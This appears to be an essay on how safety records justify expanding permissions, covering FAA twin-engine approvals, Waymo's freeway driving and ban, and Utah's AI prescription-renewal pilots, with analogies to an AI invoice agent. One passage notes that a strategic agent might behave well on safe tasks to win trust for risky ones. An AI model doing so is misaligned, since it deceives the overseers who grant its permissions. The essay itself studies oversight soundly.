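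The FAA therefore uses rules other than the shutdown limit to deal with shared causes. Airlines must avoid scheduling the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit, so that a mechanic cannot repeat a mistake on both engines. Most new designs must also warn the crew of low fuel while there is still enough to reach an airport.

### Why short flights were good evidence about long ones

Pilots who lose an engine over the Atlantic have to fly farther on the other one than pilots over Kansas do, but an engine bearing wears out in much the same way in both places. The FAA could therefore count shutdowns across the world fleet, whether or not the aircraft was on a long-range route.

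Short routes are in some ways a harder test of an engine than ocean crossings. An FAA review in the Federal Register (2003) found that the engine shutdown rate was 6 to 16 times the average during takeoff, 2.5 to 4.5 times the average during climb, and lowest during cruise. An engine on short flights makes many more takeoffs per hour than one crossing an ocean, so its record should, if anything, overstate the danger of long flights.

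The short-route record covered most of the ways an engine could fail, but some failures happen only on long flights. For example, water can collect in an engine on the ground and freeze after hours in the cold at high altitude. In the original flight tests of the Boeing 777, only 91 of 1,000 flights lasted two hours or more. In 2003 the FAA dropped the requirement for 1,000 flights and called for long ones, including diversions on one engine. The ordinary method of approval also requires a test flight to show that the crew can complete a diversion with one engine stopped and other equipment failing.

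It also helped that everyone survives an ordinary engine shutdown. The pilots land on the other engine, and mechanics can take the failed one apart. The manufacturer must report the cause, the weather and the phase of flight for every shutdown, and must supply a fix that it has shown to work. No fix is required if nobody can find the cause, if no fix is feasible, or if the fleet already meets the 0.02 limit (0.01 for approval beyond 180 minutes). Boeing and General Electric wanted to be able to stop once the fixes were predicted to bring the rate down to the limit. The FAA refused, because it had learned from experience to fix as many causes as possible to make up for problems that nobody had foreseen. When it began approving aircraft for 120 minutes in 1985, it had no numerical limit on shutdowns and tried to have every known problem corrected.

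Even a shutdown needs a careful definition. Airlines objected to a draft that might have counted engines the crew had never shut down. The final rule counts it as a shutdown when a pilot briefly switches an engine off and on again, but not when the engine relights automatically. It also excludes cases where an engine keeps running but doesn't give the thrust the pilots want. Manufacturers still have to report and investigate those cases, so the FAA learns of many failures that aren't counted in the shutdown rate.

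### The 777: approval without a service record

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 across oceans from the start, before it had a service record. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out how the aircraft could qualify. Boeing had to design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns, show that it had removed the causes of problems on its earlier aircraft, and pass extra tests. These included 3,000 simulated flights for an engine on the ground and 1,000 real flights for the aircraft. The tests had to go about as well as they would for an already approved aircraft, and Boeing had to keep reporting and fixing problems after the 777 entered service.

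The FAA granted 180 minutes on 30 May 1995, about a week before United Airlines began commercial flights. FlightGlobal reported that the European authorities were set to grant only 120. Under the usual American procedure, an aircraft flew at 120 minutes for a year before it could move up to 180.

In hindsight, both sides were partly right. For at least a year after the 777 entered service with each of its three engine types, no engine shut down in flight, so a one-year count of shutdowns would have found none. Serious design problems then appeared in all three types, and their shutdown rates peaked at 0.016, 0.018 and, for one month, 0.021. One engine lost oil pressure because somebody had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line during an upgrade, and the same problem recurred on another engine six weeks later. According to the Federal Register review, a more thorough inspection of the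 engines from the 3,000-cycle tests could have revealed most of the early problems. Inspectors had seen some of the signs but classed them as minor. The FAA now requires a complete teardown and an analysis of anything abnormal.

Boeing (1998) announced on 4 May 1998 that the longer 777-300 had received its basic certificate and 180-minute approval on the same day. Five days later, the new version of the Boeing 737 had its first engine shutdown in service. Boeing had put that aircraft through much of the 777's programme and had proposed that it qualify for 120-minute approval after only 15,000 engine-hours. The fleet flew about 30,000 engine-hours without a shutdown, then had six shutdowns in three months, from three different causes. The rate reached 0.085 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.05.

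This should not have been very surprising, because 30,000 hours without a failure shows only, by the 3/n formula, that the failure rate is probably below 0.1 per 1,000 hours, which is twice the limit for 120 minutes. The fleet was also growing so fast that new failures appeared before engineers could fix the old ones. The FAA approved the aircraft about a year after it entered service, with more than 300,000 engine-hours and a rate of 0.020 per 1,000 hours.

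### What an AI agent would need

The airliner argument could apply to some parts of the invoice agent's work. The agent reads the supplier's account number to sort an invoice, and it would need to read the same number to pay it. Suppose the agent sorts 200,000 invoices, and software that compares its readings with the suppliers' confirmed details finds 20 mistakes, or 1 in 10,000. No money has moved, and engineers can examine each mistake to find its cause. If an independent check would miss 1 wrong number in 100, about 1 payment in a million would go to the wrong account because of a misreading. Showing a rate that low from payments alone would take about 3 million payments without such an error.

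As with engines, the two failures have to be independent. If the check is a second copy of the same model, the agent and the check could both misread a blurred scan. If that happens with 1 misreading in 20, at least 1 payment in 200,000 would go to the wrong account, five times the original estimate. A bank's check that the name matches the account would be less likely to share the agent's mistakes.

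The sorting record would not cover a forged change of bank details. The agent could read the new number correctly and still send the money to a thief, much as a good engine stops when it has no fuel. The company would have to list the ways a payment can go wrong and find out which of them also occur in sorting. With a new agent, it would have much less evidence for such a list than aircraft engineers, who could draw on decades of investigated failures. It would also struggle to replace the service record with design evidence, as Boeing did, because nobody can inspect a language model's internals and show that a particular fault is gone.

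FAA approval applies to a particular aircraft and engine, with specified parts and maintenance, much as an agent's record applies to only one version of the agent. When manufacturers produced more powerful versions of the 777's engines, they repeated only the tests relevant to the changes. Testing so selectively is harder to justify for a language model, because retraining it for one task can change how it does others.

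An engine also cannot run more carefully on short flights to qualify for long ones, but a strategic agent might behave well on safe tasks to be trusted with risky ones. The airliner argument therefore works best for mistakes such as misreading a number, and gives little assurance that an agent won't deliberately cause harm.

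## Waymo: how city driving counts towards permission for freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It started on city streets and added freeways years later, after building a large and very good record in cities. In November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways anyway, because they kept driving into construction zones.

### California's permits and Waymo's order of expansion

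The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permission in stages. A company first gets a permit to test its cars with a trained driver at the wheel, then one to test them with nobody at the wheel, and finally a deployment permit to offer them to the public. To carry passengers, it also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has separate permits for rides with and without a driver, and for free trial rides and paid ones. The DMV's permits specify where the cars may drive, so it can withdraw permission for one kind of road and leave the rest in place.

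Waymo expanded in a similar order, first on city streets and then on freeways:

| Who is in the car | San Francisco streets | Freeways |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist at the wheel | August 2021, with selected public riders | Years of testing |
| Nobody at the wheel, employees as riders | March 2022 | January 2024 in Phoenix, August 2024 in San Francisco |
| Nobody at the wheel, paying public | August 2023 | November 2025 |

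Waymo therefore supplemented its city record with 22 months of driverless freeway rides for employees before offering such rides to the public. Employees probably understand the risk better than ordinary passengers do, but road workers and other drivers face the same danger whoever is riding.

### How good the city record is

Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, or about 183 where human drivers would have had about 1,024. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about 3 instead of 58.

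The comparison works as follows:

1. Waymo counts every crash in which one of its cars was involved and somebody was hurt, whoever was at fault. The counts come from reports that federal rules require.
2. For the human rate, it divides the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same areas, leaving out freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since crash rates differ a lot between neighbourhoods.
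4. It raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.

The correction in step 4 relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, which also fell by 82%, so the correction is unlikely to explain much of the result.

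Waymo's own researchers do this work, though they have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study found Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. The two studies count different crashes over different years, so the 68% and 82% figures could both be right.

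Critics have also questioned what the figures represent. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts complained the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT said that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the older miles may come from a different system.

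The comparison excludes freeways, which is its biggest limitation for a decision about them. Waymo says it excluded them because it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

### From the first public freeway rides to the ban

Waymo's cars began driving into freeway construction zones about five months after the public freeway rides started. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, lists 13 cases. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. The filing attributes the cases to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

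Waymo restricted freeway driving after each cluster. It then updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and passenger rides returned gradually from late July.

Incidents in closed freeway lanes continued after the fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

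The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five markets that had them the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), its second nationwide pause of the year. It then recalled the software in all 4,488 of its cars because of the problem with closed lanes, and was still working on a fix on 30 November. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has not said how long its review will take.

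Waymo can still collect that proof under the ban. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the restriction applies to the deployment and driverless-testing permits, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The cars can therefore keep encountering closed lanes while a person is ready to take over. This evidence is less direct, because if a specialist takes over before the car has chosen a lane, nobody sees whether it would have driven into the closure. In the same way, a company doesn't see the result of a payment that an approver stops.

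### What the city record could have predicted

Much of driving is the same on city streets and freeways. On both, the car has to see a motorcycle, judge how fast another vehicle is approaching and brake in time. Where the same parts can fail in the same way, a record on one kind of road is good evidence about the other, as it is for aircraft engines on short and long routes. The city record gave some reason to expect few freeway collisions, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents involving closed lanes.

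In a city construction zone, a car that can't interpret the cones at 25 miles per hour can usually stop. Stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, so the software has to weigh one hazard against another at high speed. The spring recall filing describes a failure to do this, which city driving would rarely test for. City driving also doesn't include freeway ramps with closure signs or patrol cars slowing several lanes of fast traffic.

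The crash statistics would have missed these failures even if they had included freeways, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything adds only crash-free miles to the record. They also missed a problem with school buses in the city. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a bus were setting off again while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a new federal inquiry into whether that fix failed, since most of the known violations came after it. Checking rule violations as well as crashes would have given an early warning that a software fix for a recognised problem might not work.

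The employee-only rides took place on freeways, so it is harder to explain why they didn't reveal the problem. Perhaps the cars drove too few miles to come across many closed lanes, or drove mostly when crews weren't working.

### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rare

Even for city driving, Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles would be enough. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n formula for a record without failures, self-driving cars would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

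Showing an improvement takes far longer, because even a better driver will have some fatal crashes, and the researcher needs enough of them to tell the two rates apart:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
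| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need methods in addition to test driving to prove their cars safe before putting them on sale.

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in the table, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths at all, including in crashes that Waymo didn't cause. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person died. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. The national rate also mixes city streets with rural highways, so it is not the right benchmark for any one kind of road.

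A large improvement is much easier to show than the 20% improvement in the table. If Waymo's cars prevent 80% of deaths, in line with their record on injuries, they would average 1.26 deaths over 578 million miles, compared with 6.3 for human drivers. The cars would have an 87% chance of being involved in no more than two deaths, which is few enough to show that they are better than human drivers. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so at that pace it would reach 578 million in about a year and a half.

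Most of those miles would still be city miles. Human drivers have fewer deaths per mile on freeways than on other roads, so Waymo has to meet a higher standard on freeways. If the human death rate on freeways is half the national average, Waymo would need to drive 550 million freeway miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers there.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

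Kalra and Paddock's formula leaves out what engineers already know about the car from its design, simulations and tests on closed tracks. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and is then updated with the results of driving. But nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible death rate, and a convenient choice of prior can make a car look safer than it is.

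Zhao, Strigini and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied a cautious version to driverless cars. The assessor has to state only one belief, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Without any deaths so far, it goes like this:

1. The assessor chooses a target death rate ε, such as a tenth of the human rate λ, and states a confidence θ that the car meets it.
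2. Many priors are consistent with that statement. The method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test. This prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above λ, where an unacceptable car is hardest to distinguish from a good one.
3. A car with death rate r has a chance of about e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a death. By Bayes' rule, the confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers is then at least

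θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−λn)).

With the RAND figure for λ and a target of a tenth of it, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Initial confidence that the car meets the target | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

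An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more miles than Kalra and Paddock require. The method reduces the miles needed only if the earlier evidence is strong, and the result is only as reliable as that evidence. If an assessor's 90% confidence comes from city driving and simulations of city streets, they can't justify using it for freeways.

Driving can also never confirm the target itself. If the claim is that the car's death rate is at most ε, the worst prior puts the remaining probability just above ε. A car with that rate would do practically as well in any test as one that just meets the target, so confidence stays at θ however far the car drives. After one death, the assessor also has to say how safe a car could possibly be, because otherwise the worst prior would include a car so safe that it would almost never have had the crash.

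### More miles or different miles

Both calculations assume that the test miles resemble the miles the claim covers. When they do, Waymo can fill gaps in its evidence by driving more. For instance, it has too few city miles to compare death rates, and will probably have enough within a few years. But more city driving won't show how the cars behave at a closed freeway lane.

Suppose a car comes across a closed lane once in every 10,000 freeway miles and wrongly enters 1 in 100 of those lanes, or one per million miles. Three million freeway miles would give a 95% chance of at least one wrong entry. The car would never meet a closed freeway lane in 271 million miles of city driving, so those miles would provide no evidence that the problem was absent.

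Counting encounters therefore makes more sense than counting miles. To show that the car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed lanes, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Cars on ordinary routes would have to drive 30 million miles to meet that many closures, but many closures are planned, so Waymo could send cars to them with specialists at the wheel. It could stage rarer events, such as a police traffic break, on a closed track.

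Simulation can also supply encounters, but somebody has to choose them. Waymo simulated real fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Replaying human crashes is a good test of whether the software avoids human mistakes, but it won't reveal mistakes that people rarely make, such as driving between the cones into a closed lane. Some of these will appear only when the cars drive on the new roads, which is a strong reason to keep a person at the wheel at first.

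The company should likewise count how many changes to suppliers' bank details the invoice agent has handled, not how many invoices. Staff could test the agent by sending it forged requests to change bank details, with a clerk able to cancel the payment. If the agent fails, the company can withdraw permission for that one kind of task, as California did. To do that, it has to log failures by kind of task, including those that happened to do no damage.

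## Utah's AI prescription renewals: a written rule for removing the doctor's check

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions. No other US state had approved such a programme, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). At first a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Once the system has handled a number of patients set in the agreement, doctors check only a sample, after those renewals have gone to the pharmacy.

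State and federal law don't normally let an AI program handle prescriptions. Utah waived its restrictions, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) runs the trial.

### What the agreement allows

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal works like this:

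1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks the patient up in Surescripts, a record of the prescriptions that pharmacies have dispensed.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, and recent illnesses and blood tests.
4. It approves the renewal, or passes the case to a doctor if something is unclear or worrying.

The original list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including blood pressure pills, contraceptives and antidepressants. It leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

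The doctor's check changes in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What doctors check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in that phase.

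The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass marks. A second agreement, with Legion Health, sets pass marks for the company's system, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they check before the prescription is issued, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they check afterwards.

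The Office has since tightened Doctronic's rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now has to reach 250 prescriptions by itself, and the Office has to approve the move to phase two. This is an improvement because only 5 of the 192 entries are drugs that prevent blood clots. If patients asked for every drug equally often, 250 renewals across all groups would include only six or seven for those drugs. Even if doctors objected to none of seven renewals, their long-run objection rate could still be 35%.

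### What 250 or 1,000 cases can show

Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases, and the second allows at most nine in 1,000. The true disagreement rate could be quite a bit higher than the observed one:

| Result | Observed disagreement rate | Highest true rate consistent with it (one-sided 95%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None in 250 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 4 in 250 | 1.6% | 3.6% |
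| 9 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

The last column extends the 3/n formula to records with some failures. It shows that a system can pass the 98% check with a true agreement rate of about 96.4%. To show with 95% confidence that doctors disagree less than 2% of the time, Legion could have at most one disagreement in 250. To show that they disagree less than 1% of the time, it could have at most four in 1,000.

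It also helps to ask how often systems of different quality would pass:

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first check | Chance of passing the second check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

The second check is much better at catching a weak system, but doctors make it after the prescriptions have gone out. If they disagree with 2% of decisions, about 20 of the 1,000 prescriptions would have gone out before a doctor questioned them. The table assumes each company gets one attempt, and a company that can repeat a failed check is more likely to pass.

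These calculations treat the cases as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the system has misunderstood a patient's history, it may repeat the mistake on each prescription.

Phase three gives much weaker protection. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals a month and doctors review 5% of them. If a model update raises the share of inappropriate renewals to 3%, there is a 22% chance that the month's sample of 50 will contain none of them.

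### The first five months

In May 2026, the Office published results for the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare reported. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. For 97% of the recommendations, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

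The system passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor. The doctors considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious, so the system wrongly held back about 9 of every 100 requests. Because doctors also review the cases the system holds back, more is known about those cases than most lenders know about the applicants they refuse.

Fierce Healthcare called the sample small and gave no number. It was probably fewer than 250 patients, since the pilot was still in phase one, though the Office could have extended that phase. If there were 200 requests, the 91% agreement rate would be based on 144 recommendations, about 13 of them disagreements. The 95% interval for the disagreement rate would then be roughly 5% to 15%.

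Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals. The Office has started an independent review, but the published figures come from the company. The pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. Its first term ran until October 2026, and the Office says it must approve any extension.

On these figures, Doctronic's system would have failed Legion's first check. Legion's limit is 4 disagreements in 250 cases, but an agreement rate of 91% means 22 or 23, and 97% means 7 or 8. This suggests that the choice of pass mark matters a lot. It isn't evidence that Legion's system is better, because the two companies handle different drugs and may count disagreements differently.

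How disagreements are counted matters just as much. The 97% figure comes from a lenient count, because a second doctor reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the score. Out of 100 recommendations, the first doctor questioned 9, and the second also had doubts about roughly 3 of those. If the second doctor had reviewed all 100 and questioned 9 in total, the other 6 would have been among the 91 that the first doctor approved. At least one doctor would still have approved 97, but both would have approved only 85.

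On the same assumption, the two doctors would have given the same verdict 88 times out of 100. This fits the State of Utah's slides for its medical board. *Healthcare AI*, as the slides are titled, reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

A system can match 98% of doctors' verdicts only if the doctors agree with each other at least 96% of the time. If 2% of doctors would object to the system's decision on any given file, two doctors picked at random would disagree on 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, of files. They would disagree less often if the objections were concentrated on a few difficult files. So Legion can meet its threshold only if doctors disagree much less about psychiatric renewals than they seem to about Doctronic's, or if it counts disagreements leniently.

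### Why agreement isn't the same as safety

The doctor is judging a file the system put together. TechTarget reported that in the 9% of cases where the first doctor did not agree, the doctor wanted more information, such as confirmatory lab results. These disagreements are therefore better evidence of gaps in the file than of how well the system reasons.

The bigger problem is that the doctor can't see some gaps in a patient's history. The Office's memorandum lists what a full medical record may contain that a record of dispensed drugs does not, such as recent kidney tests, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, a pregnancy, or a hospital letter stopping the drug. Suppose that 20 patients in 1,000 have recently developed kidney disease and 15 of them don't mention it. The system recommends renewal for all 15, the doctor reads the same history and agrees, and the score goes up by 15 correct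 answers. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that its chair, Alan Smith, raised this problem at a meeting in May, noting that patients may leave out parts of their history on purpose or by accident.

As with two engines that run out of fuel, the system and the doctor fail together because both depend on the same incomplete history.

The Office considered requiring access to full records but decided against it. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, but let them decline both and give a reason. It argued that many patients have no regular doctor, and that a strict rule would shut out the people who might benefit most.

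Agreement would also rise if doctors began approving cases without reading them closely. The company's doctors may have a reason to be lenient, because their agreement moves the company towards phase two.

The pilot has produced little evidence on whether people stay healthy, which is what patients and the state ultimately care about. About three months after launch, the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the Office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside test had found possible weaknesses to deliberate attempts to trick the system, but the Office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

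That is mildly reassuring, but doctors checked every renewal in those months, so the results reflect the system and the doctors together. The agreement includes a planned yearly review of clinical outcomes. It also requires Doctronic to report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell Doctronic.

Measuring patients' health directly would take a much larger trial. Suppose that 1% of patients have a serious problem with a renewed drug within 90 days, and that the AI system would double this to 2%. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the system or to a doctor would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Phases one and two together have 1,250 patients and no comparison group. The Office also acknowledges that patients choose whether to use the system and may differ from those who don't, so comparing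 them with ordinary patients could mislead. A doctor's opinion is an attractive substitute because it is available the same day, and it can catch obvious mistakes well before a trial of outcomes could.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Office and strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately, pending further discussion. It argued that each prescription renewal, though it looks routine, needs a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, it warned, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and said that financial motives must not override the duty to have medical professionals review such programmes first.

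The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care, because a doctor reviewed every renewal. It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the system asks the same kinds of questions a doctor would, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The state denied having any financial interest in the result and invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

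Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state pointed out that the board should have approved the letter in a public meeting. On 21 May, the members present voted unanimously to ratify it. They also voted to hold a joint meeting with the Office, and the board later set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the Office.

The state's reply, that a doctor checks everything, is a convincing reason not to stop the trial in phase one. It is much less convincing about the later phases, where a patient can receive the drug before any doctor has looked at the case, and it can't justify removing the doctor's check.

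The Office gave a better argument for the later phases in its May memorandum by comparing the system with how people actually get renewals. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. In most states, including Utah, pharmacists can give some emergency refills based only on what the patient has had before. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking the drug, and the Office cites an estimate linking failure to take prescribed medicines with about 125,000 US deaths a year.

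If ordinary renewals are often careless, the board is comparing the AI system with a standard that doctors don't always meet. But the Office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and missing test results matter most in long-term illness. The Office also says there is limited precise national data on how closely doctors review renewals. The pilot therefore lacks a well-measured baseline, and collecting one would help settle the argument. Independent doctors could review a random sample of ordinary renewals alongside the system's, without knowing which were which.

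### New companies and first prescriptions

Utah expanded the programme in autumn 2026. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* on three new pilots that could eventually provide drugs and care plans without human review. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Neither had begun by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

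The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its system can write a patient's first prescription. It treats mild and moderate acne in adults, using photographs of the face and structured questions, and can prescribe only approved creams and gels. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily. After that, a doctor reviews a weekly sample.

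The Office's published rule for pilots of this kind is stricter in some ways than Doctronic's original one. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and no missed "hard stops". These are conditions, such as pregnancy, that require the system to block the case or hand it to a person. If a patient is severely injured, the system goes back to full review by doctors.

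Agreement of 95% is a fairly low bar for a small trial, because five disagreements in 100 cases are consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. The rule on hard stops is stricter, but its value depends on how many such cases the trial includes. If only 20 patients in the first stage have a condition that should stop the system, it could catch all 20 and still have a true miss rate of up to 14%. Testers could add many more cases by posing as patients with these conditions.

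Doctronic's record comes from another company's system doing a different job, so it doesn't justify Nolla's permission. Utah has mostly limited the risk by choosing a condition where a wrong prescription is unlikely to do lasting harm. That is a sensible way to start, but the state couldn't learn much from a good record on acne creams about how well the system would prescribe heart drugs.

### Adding drugs that have no record

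Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had left all injectables off its list for safety, but hoped to add some once the system was "proven safe and effective". He mentioned diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and weight loss. The proof would come from the drugs already on the list, none of which is injectable.

Some of the system's record on the listed drugs should apply to insulin, because it has to identify the patient, read the label and check for interactions whatever the drug is. The list includes glipizide and glimepiride, two diabetes tablets that can lower blood sugar too far, as injected insulin can. The system's record of picking up warning signs in patients on those tablets is therefore useful evidence about insulin. Its record on antihistamines doesn't provide that evidence, and neither record shows whether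 it would notice that a patient was injecting insulin incorrectly.

The permitted drugs are also an unusually favourable sample. The Office and its advisers removed drugs where missing information was most likely to cause harm, and the system passes doubtful cases to doctors. Even so, separating safe drugs from unsafe ones has been hard. The Office says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but in the same memorandum it proposed requiring laboratory results for some blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It has also removed flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the original list.

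A similar problem could arise if the company makes the system less cautious. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more requests. The aim would be to approve the 9 in 100 it had held back unnecessarily, but a looser system would probably also approve some of the 19 it had rightly held back. The old agreement rate would not cover those extra approvals. The Office has said it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution.

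The state can avoid relying on transfer by letting the system propose renewals of injectables while a doctor checks each one before issue, as in phase one. If the doctor is careful, this should add little risk compared with an ordinary renewal, and it would produce a record of the system's performance on those drugs. The revised rule already moves toward this approach, because each group of drugs has to qualify separately for phase two.

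The rule's weakness is that it requires 250 prescriptions in every group, although the Office says it requires more evidence when the risk is higher. For blood thinners, the Office has proposed extra screening questions and regular doctor visits, but not a larger sample. If a bad renewal of an injectable does ten times as much harm as a bad renewal of a tablet, the state would need about 2,500 renewals without a disagreement, instead of 250, to keep the expected harm equally low.

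## Claude Code: permission prompts as a source of evidence

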